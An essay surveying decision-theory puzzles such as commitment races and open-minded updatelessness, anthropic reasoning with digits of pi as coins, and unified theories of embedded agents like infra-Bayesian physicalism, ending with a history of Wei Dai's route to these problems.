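A simple game, which Soares and Fallenstein take from Vladimir Slepnev, shows how thinking less can be an advantage. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. One player is an updateless agent that can simulate the other perfectly. The other is a human who knows this and little else. The human writes 9, confident that the agent will predict it. The agent writes 1 because that is its best reply, so it gets one dollar and the human gets nine, even though the agent is the better predictor.

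The agent might do better by settling on 9 before it works out what the human will do. But if the human reasons the same way, they both write 9 and get nothing. *The Commitment Races problem*, which later writers often build on, makes the same point with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. Agents in such situations have a reason to commit as early as possible, and therefore before they have thought carefully.

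For agents that can predict one another, the order of reasoning matters more than the order of events in time. If one agent chooses a policy without calculating the other's choice, and the other calculates that policy and adapts to it, the first agent has in effect moved first. People who work on these problems call this order logical time. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai lists as difficulties that commitment races extend into logical time and that the most obvious version of logical updatelessness doesn't clearly work. The two are connected, because an agent that acts on probabilities from before it calculated anything has committed itself very early in logical time. This protects it against opponents who would exploit its predictions, but two such agents can end up like the players who both write 9. Diffractor's scheme corrects for the special power of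 early commitments with what *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* calls a fudge factor.

*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) considers what an agent should do if it commits early and then thinks of something it had missed. It uses a version of Chicken in which Alice faces a driver who can predict her policy. She gets 0 if the other driver swerves and she doesn't, −1 if she alone swerves, and −10 if they crash. A normal driver who foresees that Alice will never swerve will swerve, so never swerving is her best policy. Suppose, though, that there is a probability c that the driver is crazy and will drive straight whatever Alice does. Never swerving is then worth −10c, while a policy of swerving when the other driver doesn't is worth −1, so Alice should be ready to swerve if c is above one in ten.

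The difficulty arises if Alice had never thought of crazy drivers when she made her commitment. A closed-minded agent keeps its commitment and crashes. An open-minded agent asks which policy it should have chosen at the start, given the possibilities it now recognises. If it now thinks c should have been above one in ten, it swerves. But a normal driver can foresee this and drive straight at Alice to make her think of crazy drivers. She then gets −1 against someone who would otherwise have swerved.

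Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the policy that is best according to its improved starting probabilities. They prefer to accept the exploitation. A commenter under *Open-minded updatelessness* objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value, and Macé and colleagues replied that the agent gives up no expected value in the relevant sense. Both are right by their own standards, because revoking is a mistake according to the probabilities Alice had when she committed herself, but not according to the ones she now thinks she should have had.

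Some people expect superintelligent agents to escape these problems by being updateless. Soto (2024) argues against this in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, drawing partly on work with Demski on logical updatelessness. He knows of no very satisfactory way to implement the idea, and he doubts that it would greatly improve bargaining between agents. The number game supports his doubt about bargaining, because two updateless players still have to agree on who gets the larger share.

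### Several gaps under one name

When people say that updateless choice needs a theory of logical uncertainty, they could mean a theory of what probability to give each possible result of an unfinished calculation, what would happen if the agent returned an output that it never actually returns, or how much the agent should calculate before fixing the starting point from which it evaluates its policies.

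These problems are separate. Unlimited computing power would settle every digit of pi, but it would make counterpossibles harder to handle, as it does with Dai's algorithm. A perfect account of counterpossibles, in turn, wouldn't determine how much to pay for a ticket on the digit. The problem of choosing a starting point doesn't depend on mathematics either, since Demski's lizards and Alice's crazy driver cause trouble without any calculation that is hard to finish.

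The history also supports this. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein thought a better understanding of logical uncertainty might plausibly clarify counterpossibles. Two years later, logical induction greatly improved our understanding of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, but Garrabrant and colleagues listed counterpossibles among the problems it left open. Dai still listed them as unsolved in 2023. Logical induction is only a partial theory, and a fuller one might do better, but this advance in logical uncertainty brought surprisingly little progress on the other problems.

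Logical updatelessness helps with counterpossibles, which is one good reason to treat the two problems together. An agent that hasn't yet worked out its own output gives every possible output some probability, so it can condition on any of them without dividing by zero. Going back to that earlier state of knowledge ensures that the conditional probabilities exist, but something else has to make them reasonable. The agent with the cosmic ray also gave every act some probability, and it still drew the wrong conclusion.

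Only one part of the problem, assigning probabilities to unproved statements, is wholly about uncertainty in mathematics, and it is the part that logical induction handles best. Counterpossibles are at least as much a problem about choice. The starting point is partly a problem about which probabilities an agent should stay committed to, and here the technical work comes closest to Dai's interest in metaphilosophy. In a comment under *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one of the people who first proposed open-minded updatelessness explained that an agent could revise its starting probabilities by becoming aware of new possibilities or by doing "philosophy", meaning reflecting on the principles for setting such probabilities. Nobody has written the second method down as an algorithm.

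## Anthropic puzzles in which the coin is a mathematical fact

A digit of pi can replace the coin in the Sleeping Beauty problem, just as it can in counterfactual mugging. Suppose the researchers wake Beauty a second time, on Tuesday, only if the 1,341,735th digit of pi is even. She hasn't calculated that digit and can't do so during the experiment. The puzzle is how confident she should be that the digit is odd.

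Neal told readers that they could use this digit instead of a coin in his thought experiments, as long as nobody involved already knew it. He lists four reasons why a prediction may be uncertain: physical randomness, ignorance of the starting conditions, ignorance of one's place in the universe, and inability to work out everything a theory implies. He thinks a coin toss is probably uncertain because we don't know its starting conditions. The digit is uncertain only because nobody in the experiment has calculated it.

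### Whether one third survives

The simplest argument for one third still works. If the researchers repeated the experiment with a new digit each time, about a third of all wakings would follow an odd digit.

Other arguments have to be modified because they rely on objective chance. *Ross on Sleeping Beauty* (Weatherson 2013) discusses a rule that Jacob Ross formulated for thirders, under which Beauty's probability for each hypothesis should be proportional to its objective chance multiplied by the number of times she wakes if it is true. But the chance that a digit of pi is even is either zero or one, so Beauty would have to know the answer before she could apply the rule. The obvious fix is to replace the chance with the probability that a sensible person would give before the experiment, which is one half. The rule then depends on a theory of what a sensible person should think about unfinished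 calculations.

Weatherson's own case for one third needs a similar repair. Like Elga, he relies partly on the possibility that the coin hasn't been tossed yet on Monday, whereas the digit was settled long before. But a person who knows that it is Monday and hasn't done the calculation still has no reason to think odd more likely than even. Weatherson also argues backwards from the end of the experiment, when Beauty's credence should clearly return to one half. This argument doesn't rely on chance, so it applies to the digit unchanged.

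Ross's rule also has a problem that affects coins and digits equally. Suppose the researchers start at some distant place in pi, count the even digits before the first odd one, and wake Beauty 2^k times if there are k of them. Beforehand, the probability of exactly k is 1/2^(k+1). The rule multiplies this by the number of wakings, which gives every k the same weight, one half. But k has infinitely many possible values, and equal probabilities for all of them can't add up to one. Yet Beauty could expect to find k after reading about two digits. Weatherson agrees with Ross that cases like this are a serious problem for the rule.

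A different worry is that one of Beauty's two worlds is impossible. Armstrong illustrates the thirder's answer with parallel universes. If the coin lands heads in half of them and tails in the rest, all the wakings Beauty is comparing exist somewhere, and a third of them are in universes with heads. But if the digit is odd, it is odd in every universe, and nobody wakes on Tuesday anywhere. Someone who thinks that only real wakings count could therefore be a thirder about a quantum coin and a halfer about a digit of pi.

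But Armstrong's definition of SIA doesn't require the wakings to be real. The reasoner imagines being drawn at random from all "epistemically possible observers", meaning everyone who, for all the reasoner knows, might exist. Until Beauty calculates the digit, these include a woman who wakes on Tuesday.

*What's the deal with logical uncertainty*, an online essay, answers a related argument against giving any probability to a false statement about pi. According to that argument, a false statement about pi leads to a contradiction, from which anything follows, including that you will win a billion dollars, so a 50% chance of the statement would be worth $500 million. The essay replies that the same absurd argument would apply to a coin that has already landed, because one of its two possible results is also false. The comparison isn't perfect, since the wrong result of a coin toss is at least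 consistent. But the researchers have already told Beauty how often she wakes in each case, so she doesn't have to work out what an impossible world would be like. Someone who says one third for the coin should therefore probably say one third for the digit too.

### A trillion copies and a calculator

This conclusion is harder to accept when there are more copies. Suppose the experimenters make 10^12 copies of Beauty if the digit is even and one if it is odd. Under SIA, before doing any calculation, Beauty should give odds of a trillion to one that the digit is even.

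She then consults a calculator that gets the parity wrong once in a million times, and it reports "odd". If the digit is even, about a million of the trillion copies can expect to see that report. If it is odd, the only copy almost certainly sees it. Her odds that the digit is even are now

(½ × 10^12 × 10^−6) ÷ (½ × 1) = 10^6.

So she should still bet at a million to one that the calculator is wrong. Under SSA, with only copies of Beauty in the reference class, the answers are very different:

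| | Before the report | After the calculator reports "odd" |
|---|---|---|
| SIA | A trillion to one for "even" | A million to one for "even" |
| SSA | One to one | A million to one for "odd" |

Beauty reasons like the Presumptuous Philosopher, who uses SIA to overrule physicists. In Neal's version, the philosopher ignores almost any experiment because fraud, incompetence and bad luck are all more common than one in a trillion. Beauty can at least consult more calculators. If their errors are independent, a second report of "odd" brings her odds to one to one, and a third makes "odd" a million times more probable than "even". But real machines are never completely independent. If there is one chance in a billion that a shared fault makes them all report an even digit as odd, her odds for "even" never fall below a thousand to one, however many she consults.

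A thirder can resist this, because Weatherson's two arguments concern only Beauty's first and last wakings and so don't determine how much probability the wakings in between should get. If an odd digit meant one waking and an even digit meant a trillion, his principles would still allow a probability of up to one third for "odd". But Beauty could then no longer treat all the wakings in one world as equally likely, as most people on both sides find it natural to do.

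Neal's test, which asks what a companion with the same information would conclude, favours the extreme odds. It can be applied to a case with a trillion rooms, each with a mathematician already inside. If the digit is even, a copy of Beauty appears in every room. If it is odd, one copy appears in a room chosen at random. Each mathematician is a trillion times more likely to meet a copy if the digit is even, so for one who does, ordinary conditional probability gives odds of a trillion to one that the digit is even. Learning a mathematical fact from a physical event is not mysterious, since people do it whenever they read a calculator's display.

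The copy in the room knows everything the mathematician knows, so it is hard to see why they should disagree. But they will disagree if the copy uses SSA and counts only copies of Beauty in her reference class. Neal shows that users of SSA can restore agreement by including their companions in the reference class, but here that brings the copy's odds to about 500 billion to one for "even".

Neal himself rejects both assumptions. He proposes that people should consider everything they remember, but only as evidence that somebody has those memories. If the copies differ in small ways, such as an itch or a noise in the corridor, more copies make it more likely that one of them has exactly Beauty's memories, so his method agrees with SIA. If the copies are exact duplicates, the method gives one half, because somebody has her memories either way. If each copy has her own calculator, the method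 also makes the calculator useless as evidence, because among a trillion copies somebody is almost certain to see a wrong report. Neal mostly avoids this problem by setting aside universes large enough to contain exact duplicates.

The example seems absurd partly because it assumes that the experimenters can't make a mistake when they calculate the digit. Suppose their computer is also wrong once in a million times. If the digit is odd, they might then make a trillion copies by mistake, which raises the expected number of copies from one to about a million. Beauty's initial odds for "even" fall to a million to one, and her calculator's report brings them down to about one to one. Under SIA, she is almost certain that she has a trillion copies, and therefore that the experimenters' computer reported "even". Her own calculator reported "odd", and the two machines are equally reliable, so one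 to one is the sensible answer.

### Betting on the digit without a belief about it

An agent that chooses policies doesn't need to form any of these beliefs when it wakes. Suppose each copy whose calculator reports "odd" can pay x dollars for a ticket worth $1 if the digit is even. Let q again be the agent's starting probability of an even digit. If the agent adds up its copies' winnings, buying is worth about

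q × 10^6 × (1 − x) − (1 − q) × x.

When q is one half, the agent will pay almost a dollar, which matches SIA's odds. If it instead averages over all its copies, it must divide the first term by a trillion and will pay at most about a ten-thousandth of a cent, which matches SSA. The agent's values determine how much the number of copies matters, but not q, which requires a probability for an unproved mathematical statement.

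With a trillion copies, q also has to be extremely accurate. Suppose the agent takes its probabilities from a logical inductor that gives "even" a probability of one in a billion, which is negligible for most purposes. Before seeing any calculator's report, an agent that adds up winnings will still bet as if the odds were about a thousand to one in favor of "even". Anyone who uses SIA with the same starting probability has this problem too.

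It is also unclear whether the agent should update on its own calculations. One commenter on Dai's *Torture vs Dust vs the Presumptuous Philosopher* suggested that an updateless agent ignores what a predictor tells it about a digit but rules out a value when its own computation does so. On this view, the agent might keep betting on "even" after reading "odd" on a calculator but stop after doing the same sum in its head. Another commenter thought the agent shouldn't update on its own calculations either, since it can plan for situations that turn out to be impossible. This seems more consistent, because mental arithmetic can be wrong just as a calculator can. But q then has to come from before the agent did the sum, and there is no agreed rule for how early that should be.

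Beauty has a natural starting point if she existed before the experiment. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* describes an AI writing a successor that will face counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi. The AI can't calculate the digit, but the successor can. The AI only has to decide whether the successor should pay, which amounts to accepting or refusing a bet on the digit. Beauty makes the same kind of decision if she writes instructions for her copies beforehand. People whom the experiment creates from nothing have no earlier self to write instructions for them.

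### Which worlds contain the agent

Anthropic reasoning can depend on calculations nobody has completed, even when no one uses a digit as a coin. To weight a world by its number of observers, one has to know that number. Neal notes that scientific hypotheses are often guesses about what a more fundamental theory implies, because nobody can compute the implications exactly.

Suppose physicists know the fundamental laws and starting conditions of a deterministic universe, but haven't worked out whether intelligent life is common in it or extremely rare. The laws and starting conditions make one of these answers mathematically impossible. Before the physicists run a simulation, a philosopher who uses SIA could tell them that life is common. If the simulation then showed that life was rare, the philosopher could insist that the code had a bug. In Beauty's case, an error in the experimenters'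 computer could explain an unlikely number of copies, but here the number of observers follows directly from the mathematics.

Dai's algorithm has a similar difficulty, because it has to work out which programs on its list run the agent. In a world with two programs, one might run a single copy of Beauty, while the other searches the whole numbers for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture and runs a trillion copies of her if it finds one. If she starts out 99% confident that the conjecture is true, SIA implies that on waking she should think it false, at odds of about ten billion to one. She can't always avoid such problems by working out what each program does, because a method that could tell, for every program, whether it ever runs her would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

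One also has to decide what counts as a copy, which is only partly a mathematical question. Mathematics determines whether two programs always give the same outputs, although no general method can find the answer in every case, but not whether a program that behaves like Beauty has experiences like hers. When Neal argues that a predictor's simulation of a person would be another conscious being, he assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works rather than what it is made of. Someone who knew every theorem could still reject functionalism and so count fewer observers.

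### Ordinary coins and a small literature

Very few people have studied the link between self-location and logical uncertainty directly. *Sleeping Beauty as a Mind Killer* counts 161 posts about the Sleeping Beauty problem. Mathematical coins, by contrast, appear mainly in a few online posts, comment threads and passing remarks like Neal's. Yudkowsky used a binary digit of pi to set the colours of his twenty rooms, but his argument works just as well with an ordinary coin. There seems to be no theorem about mathematical coins comparable to Piccione and Rubinstein's result on forgetful agents.

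The usual anthropic puzzles don't need a theory of logical uncertainty. Sleeping Beauty knows that the coin is fair and how many times she wakes for each outcome, and the arithmetic is easy. Even if she knew every mathematical truth, she would still have to choose between one half and one third. The original Presumptuous Philosopher also specifies how many observers each theory implies, so nobody has to calculate that number.

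An ordinary coin toss is unpredictable mainly because people don't know its exact starting conditions, which unlimited computing power wouldn't supply. This distinguishes it from a coin that is a mathematical fact, although one could object that the ordinary toss is also a mathematical fact if the universe is deterministic. Along similar lines, a commenter under *Sleeping Beauty as a Mind Killer* observed that Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, uses deterministic programs as its hypotheses and so can't directly express "a fair coin will be flipped".

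Demski and Garrabrant make the broader claim that nobody fully understands even ordinary reasoning about the physical world, partly because nobody has found a satisfactory way to combine logic with probability. If they are right, anthropic reasoning does depend on a theory of logical uncertainty, but so does ordinary reasoning such as weather forecasting.

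## Attempts at one theory covering all three problems

If decision theory, anthropic reasoning and logical uncertainty share a core, it should be possible to state it as a theory. Demski and Garrabrant trace all three problems to the fact that real agents are part of the world they reason about, but they don't offer a theory. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel (2021) built a formal theory in which an agent has beliefs about physics and about the outputs of programs, and finds itself by working out where its own program is running.

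### Agents inside the world

Demski and Garrabrant explain their diagnosis with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He affects the game only by pressing buttons and learns about it only from the screen, and he is clever enough to hold in his head every game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. Theorists have a good model of Alexei in AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised learning agent, which considers every computable environment and chooses the acts with the highest expected reward. They have no equally good model of Emmy. AIXI is uncomputable, so it cannot be part of any environment it considers.

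Each of the three problems appears when Emmy loses something that Alexei could rely on:

| Alexei's position | Emmy's position | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The game responds only to his button presses | The world may contain copies or models of her | Newcomb-like choice |
| He is outside the game, and there is one of him | Several beings may share her experiences | Self-location |
| He can think through every possible game | She is too small to work out what her beliefs imply | Logical uncertainty |

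The problems of decision theory and anthropic reasoning can arise from a single situation. Demski and Garrabrant imagine two robots, Emmy Model 1 and Emmy Model 2, with the same code and the same experiences. They ask whether Model 1 should choose as if she controlled both, which is a Newcomb-like problem. She also can't tell from her experiences which robot she is, which is the difficulty Sleeping Beauty faces.

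Logical uncertainty arises because Emmy is small compared with her world. Demski and Garrabrant also connect her size to copying, because a world much larger than the agent has room for copies of her. Being a small part of a large world is therefore enough to make all three problems possible, though not inevitable.

Demski and Garrabrant list four complications for an embedded agent: it has no well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about and improve itself, and it is made of the same sort of parts as everything else. They warn against treating these as a partition, because they are "very entangled with each other". The complications suggest four research areas: decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation (creating a smarter successor that one can trust) and subsystem alignment (keeping one's own parts from working against one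 another). They write that these areas "are not four separate problems" but subproblems of the single concept of embedded agency. Newcomb-like choice belongs to decision theory, while anthropic reasoning and logical uncertainty both belong to embedded world-models.

This is a good reason to think the three problems have a common origin, but many other problems share it. For example, trusting a smarter successor and controlling one's own subgoals also become difficult once an agent is part of its world. If embeddedness is the core, it is not specific to choice, self-location and mathematics.

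Demski and Garrabrant's best argument for treating belief and choice together uses the example of a map of an unfinished road, where the construction crew will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong. No map can be accurate, because the crew would respond to a different map by building a different road. An agent whose beliefs affect the world has the same problem, so a theory of its beliefs can't always ignore their effects. This counts against the idea that decision theory depends on the theory of belief the way engineering depends on mathematics, at least where other people can read the agent's mind.

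### Embedded versions of AIXI

One way to try to model Emmy is to put AIXI inside its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examine the most direct method, in which the agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. They prove that this can fail even in a world where each observation simply repeats the agent's last action. For some sequence of actions that no computer could generate, the agent never settles into confidence that the next observation will match. A technical correction that makes the agent's probabilities add up to one lets it learn any deterministic environment. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent's own policy would ever produce such a sequence.

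Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed. It uses an idealised device called a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. The oracle lets an agent consider worlds that contain agents as powerful as itself. But the agent still has unlimited computing power, which Wyeth and Hutter call a serious limitation.

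Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues at Google (2025) extend this approach in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Each of their agents forms beliefs about whole universes that include its own behaviour, and predicts its own actions as well as its observations. It may therefore learn about other agents from its own actions. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it expects the copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates.

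Meulemans and colleagues also show that this expectation follows from a preference for simple hypotheses. They measure the similarity between an agent's policy and its environment as

log [ w(universe) ÷ ( w(policy) × w(environment) ) ],

where w is the prior probability, which roughly halves with every extra bit needed to describe something. Suppose the agent's code takes 1,000 bits to describe, and the environment is mostly another copy of it. Two separate descriptions would take about 2,000 bits, but describing the code once and adding "run this twice" might take 1,020. The similarity is then about 980 bits, so the agent considers this universe about 2^980 times more probable than it would if it treated itself and its environment as unrelated. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a prior of this type always connects some policies and environments, and that there is no upper limit on the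 strength of the connection.

Meulemans and colleagues give a theory of how an agent embedded in its world, among others who predict it, can predict and choose, but the theory doesn't cover all three problems. Each agent begins with its own stream of actions and observations, so the question of how Beauty should divide her confidence between Monday and Tuesday doesn't arise. The theory also leaves out logical uncertainty. Meulemans and colleagues say that explicit reasoning can help an imperfect predictor, but that their ideal agent would gain nothing from it, because its predictions are already perfect given what it has observed.

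### Beliefs about physics and programs

Vanessa Kosoy, then a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, started from a different weakness in AIXI. A Bayesian learner has strong guarantees only if the true world is among its hypotheses, and an agent can't hold a complete description of a world larger than itself. Infra-Bayesianism, the theory she published with Appel, replaces the single probability distribution with a set of them. The agent doesn't weight the members of the set against one another, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. It chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected result across the set.

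*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two slot machines. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown and possibly hostile mechanism resets both probabilities before every play. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second machine, because it guarantees at least a 0.4 chance of paying out, while the first guarantees only 0.3. A Bayesian agent would first have to choose a prior over the possible pairs of probabilities, although a uniform prior leads to the same choice.

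When an infra-Bayesian agent makes an observation, it keeps a record of what its policy would have earned in the cases it can now rule out, so the policy that looked best before the observation still looks best after it, as updateless choice requires.

Physicalism adds beliefs about programs. Kosoy and Appel call a complete list of what every program outputs a computational universe. In one computational universe 7 × 9 is 63 and in another it is 42, and an agent that hasn't done the multiplication may consider both. Each hypothesis is an imprecise belief about the computational and the physical universe together. The two are usually connected. If someone runs a program on a laptop, for example, what appears on the screen depends on the program's output.

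Kosoy and Appel use this connection to define which programs the universe is running. Roughly, the universe is running a program if the physical world would look different depending on the program's output. Suppose a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if a certain program outputs 1, and with probability 0.3 if it outputs 0. The two predictions overlap by 0.3 for "on" and 0.1 for "off", or 0.4 in total, so the probability that the universe is not running the program is at most 0.4. If the predictions didn't overlap at all, the agent could be certain that the program was running. Kosoy and Appel call the general version of this calculation the bridge transform.

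The agent finds itself by applying the test to its own source code. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022), Kosoy gives the example of an agent that wonders whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent considers different things its program might do on receiving "red room" as input, such as raising its left hand or its right. If the physical world would differ between these cases, the universe is running the agent's program on that input, so the hypothesis predicts a red room.

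A physicalist agent avoids a problem with AIXI, which describes the world only through its own observations. If someone throws a towel over AIXI's camera, "the laws of physics change when every pixel goes black" is a fairly simple hypothesis for AIXI, because "every pixel is black" is such a short description of what it sees. A physicalist agent gives this hypothesis almost no weight, because the state of one particular camera is very complicated to specify in terms of physics.

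The test works only if the agent has Knightian uncertainty about what the program outputs. With ordinary probabilities, almost every program counts as always running. The agent also needs Knightian uncertainty about its own future behaviour. To evaluate a policy, it keeps only the beliefs in which its program follows that policy. It doesn't divide by the probability of an act, so it avoids the 0 ÷ 0 that arises when an agent is certain of its own choice. The same uncertainty about programs lets the agent reason about mathematics, locate itself and compare its options. This connects the three problems much more closely than a shared origin would, and it is the best evidence so far that someone could state a common core.

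### What the theory implies for the three problems

Kosoy told Filan that infra-Bayesian agents behave more or less like agents that follow functional decision theory, and so take one box in Newcomb's problem. But Kosoy and Appel depart from Dai in one respect. Dai's updateless agent chooses what its program does on every input, including inputs that contain false memories. Kosoy and Appel argue that an agent that takes responsibility for such cases can't trust its memory, and so can't learn. Under a definition they call tentative, their agent takes responsibility for an act only if the universe also ran its program at every earlier step it remembers, and only while its computer gives correct results.

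Kosoy and Appel proved that their theory agrees with the older picture of a separate agent and environment when the environment responds only to what the agent actually does. This agreement fails if someone simulates the agent in a situation that never happened, as the predictor in counterfactual mugging might. A selfish physicalist counts whatever happens to the simulation as happening to itself. They expected to avoid this problem for unselfish agents but left it for later work, so the theory was incomplete for the kind of case that motivated updateless choice.

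On self-location, they hold that the number of copies doesn't matter. Kosoy considers two servers that run the same program in different rooms. If these count as two copies, there is no clear point at which they would become one, since the servers could be put side by side or replaced with a single machine that computes every byte twice to guard against errors. She concludes that a universe either runs the program on a given input or doesn't.

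If Beauty's two wakings are exactly alike, her program receives the same input on both days. The tails world gets no extra weight for running the program twice, so her confidence in heads should stay at one half. Likewise, a trillion identical copies would give her no reason to think that a digit of pi is even. If the wakings differ slightly, the tails world runs her program on more inputs, and she should presumably move towards one third, as under Neal's method. This is a definite answer, but someone who thinks that two identical computers could contain two people will reject the premise that identical runs add no weight.

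The results for logical uncertainty are weaker. A physicalist can't be confident of a program's output unless something in the universe computes it. For a digit of pi that nobody ever calculates, the agent must treat every value the physical world leaves open as possible, without assigning probabilities. A ticket on the digit pays out only if someone calculates it, so the agent may have a hypothesis that gives 7 a probability of one in ten. But it could equally have one that gives 7 a different probability, and Kosoy and Appel hadn't yet defined the prior that would favour simple hypotheses. Logical induction, despite its faults, includes a process that leads to one in ten.

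Kosoy also told Filan that infra-Bayesianism already handles Newcomb's problem and, to some extent, logical uncertainty, which it handles better if the agent has a computer on which to test programs. Kosoy said physicalism adds nothing further to the treatment of logical uncertainty as such, but is needed for anthropic questions and for finding the agent in the physical world. So in this theory self-location depends on the treatment of mathematics, but not the reverse.

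### Preferences the theory rules out

The theory restricts what an agent may want. Since agents use different physical descriptions of the world, Kosoy and Appel define value in terms of computations. An agent that wants paperclips must want the universe to run computations that describe a world with paperclips. To that agent, a simulated paperclip is therefore as good as a metal one. The agent also can't prefer a quantum world that simulates a classical one to a classical world that simulates a quantum one.

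A stranger restriction is the monotonicity principle, which requires the agent to consider it at least as good for more computations to run. Suppose a selfish agent's only possible experiences are of a red room and a green room. It must rank having both experiences at least as high as having only one, and it can't rank any outcome below having neither. So however much it dislikes green rooms, it can't prefer not existing to seeing one. More generally, no outcome can be worse than the destruction of everything, and creating a separate world full of suffering can never make things worse.

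This follows from how the agent identifies programs. It can be sure that a program is running but never that it isn't, because a finer description of physics might reveal computations too small to notice. An agent that prepares for the worst case must assume that any program it considers bad is already running, so it has no reason to try to prevent that program from running.

Kosoy and Appel call this odd and suggest several responses. People may not be perfect physicalists, the formalism may contain a mistake, what looks like a preference for death may be doubt that death is final, or one could accept the principle. They find the first most plausible and suggest that an imperfect physicalist might need an additional theory to predict which of several copies' experiences will be its own. But that would bring back the question about Beauty that their theory had ruled out.

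*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* argues that infra-Bayesianism has the same consequence even without physicalism, given some reasonable extra assumptions, and calls this a significant flaw.

### Repairs and first programs

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) presents a repair and credits Kosoy with the mathematics. The new version of the bridge transform starts from the possibilities in which the fewest computations run, so an agent can be confident that a program isn't running and can want to keep it that way. But it loses a useful property of the old version, under which ruling out possibilities about physics and mathematics could never add possibilities about which programs are running. In one small example, an agent that knows nothing about how programs relate to physics confidently concludes that they are unconnected.

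In the original theory, a selfish agent with several copies cared only about the one that was best off. The repair also removes this rule, so selfish agents can care about their copies in many ways. That is more realistic, but the designer must then choose among selfish preferences, which is where Dai got stuck.

The same essay argues explicitly for a common core. Kosoy developed physicalism mainly to stop agents from treating their own observations as special, as AIXI does with the towel. According to the essay, physicalism also deals with decision theory, anthropics, embedded agency and several other problems. Its argument is that it would be surprising for one solution to do so much by accident, so the theory is probably getting at a "deeper truth" about agents. This form of argument is reasonable, but the successes are less surprising than they sound. Kosoy had already applied infra-Bayesianism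 to Newcomb's problem before building physicalism on it. The anthropic success is also narrow. The agent can count its own existence as evidence for a theory that predicts it, but the question of how to weigh identical copies disappears only because physicalism doesn't represent their number.

According to the essay, the biggest gap in physicalism is that it has no theory of learning. Researchers would like a regret bound, a limit on how much worse an agent does than the best available policy. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) gives such bounds for agents with imprecise beliefs, but not for physicalist agents.

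In 2026 Aryal and colleagues wrote what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. It isn't a physicalist agent and handles only very small problems. They tested it on a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and up to $10 in the opaque one. The agent took one box exactly when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55, which is when one-boxing is better. But they had given it the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the way the prediction depends on its policy, so any program that compared the expected values of policies would have done the same.

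Another of their experiments shows that preparing for the worst can make an agent do worse. One of two slot machines paid out more often, but in risky worlds it sometimes also took away 1,000 points. When 99% of worlds were risky and a Bayesian agent believed that only 1% were, its median regret was about 610 points, compared with 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian with the right prior did as well as the infra-Bayesian. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian who knew this. A physicalist agent would apply the same caution to mathematics and to its own location, where a sensible worst case is harder to define.

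### What a successful theory would show

A good test of whether a theory unifies the three problems, rather than just combining three separate theories, is to remove one part and see whether the others still work. Infra-Bayesian physicalism does fairly well on this test. Without Knightian uncertainty about programs, the agent can no longer locate itself or compare its policies. Kosoy and Appel also changed their decision theory because the agent had to learn from memory, and their choice to value computations determined what they could say about copies. One would expect these effects if a single theory of agents explained the links between the three problems.

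Meulemans and colleagues, however, removed logical uncertainty, and their agents still reason sensibly about copies of themselves. The dependence that Kosoy and Appel found may therefore come from how they build agents rather than from the problems themselves. Meulemans and colleagues also conclude that embedded agents should reason evidentially, whereas Kosoy's agents follow something close to functional decision theory. If being part of the world determined how an agent should choose, two careful models of it should agree more closely.

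A finished theory of either kind would explain the links without appealing to a general philosophical ability. Answers to one problem would affect answers to another because all three concern an agent that must reason about programs, including its own. People would still need philosophical judgement to decide whether to accept the theory's assumptions, such as the claim that a second identical computer adds nothing, but that need wouldn't explain the links.

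## How researchers came to link the problems

The history of how researchers linked these problems is evidence about whether the problems share a core. Someone who sets out to build a single theory of choice, self-location and mathematics will naturally find links among them. But if people who started from different questions, and hadn't read one another, kept finding the same links, the links are probably in the problems themselves. Links that all go back to one person or one mailing list may only reflect what those people liked to think about.

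### Dai's route

Dai says he became interested in probability theory and its anthropic puzzles at about 20, in decision theory at 25 and in metaphilosophy at 35. He recalls that in 1998 he thought Bayesianism was almost a complete theory of knowledge, except for the question of what to expect just before being copied twice in a row. Suppose a machine copies someone, then copies one of the two resulting people. Three people now remember being the original. Counting people gives each of them a probability of one third, but halving the probability at each copying gives one half to the person who wasn't copied again and one quarter to each of the other two.

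The stages overlapped more than the ages suggest. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists a message with the subject "probability and decision theory" that Dai sent in March 1998 to the everything-list, a mailing list about the idea that all possible universes exist. In January 1999 he described a way of assigning probabilities to momentary experiences, with higher probabilities for those that a short program can pick out. Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory* treats this as a likely precursor of updateless decision theory.

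Dai's interest in unproved mathematics came instead from his own field, cryptography. In *mathematical reasoning* (2005), a message to a mailing list about advanced AI, he explained that cryptography relies on conjectures. Nobody can prove that a cipher is hard to break without proving at least that P ≠ NP. Codebreakers also use algorithms that nobody has proved correct. Dai wanted to know how people come to believe some unproved conjectures and not others.

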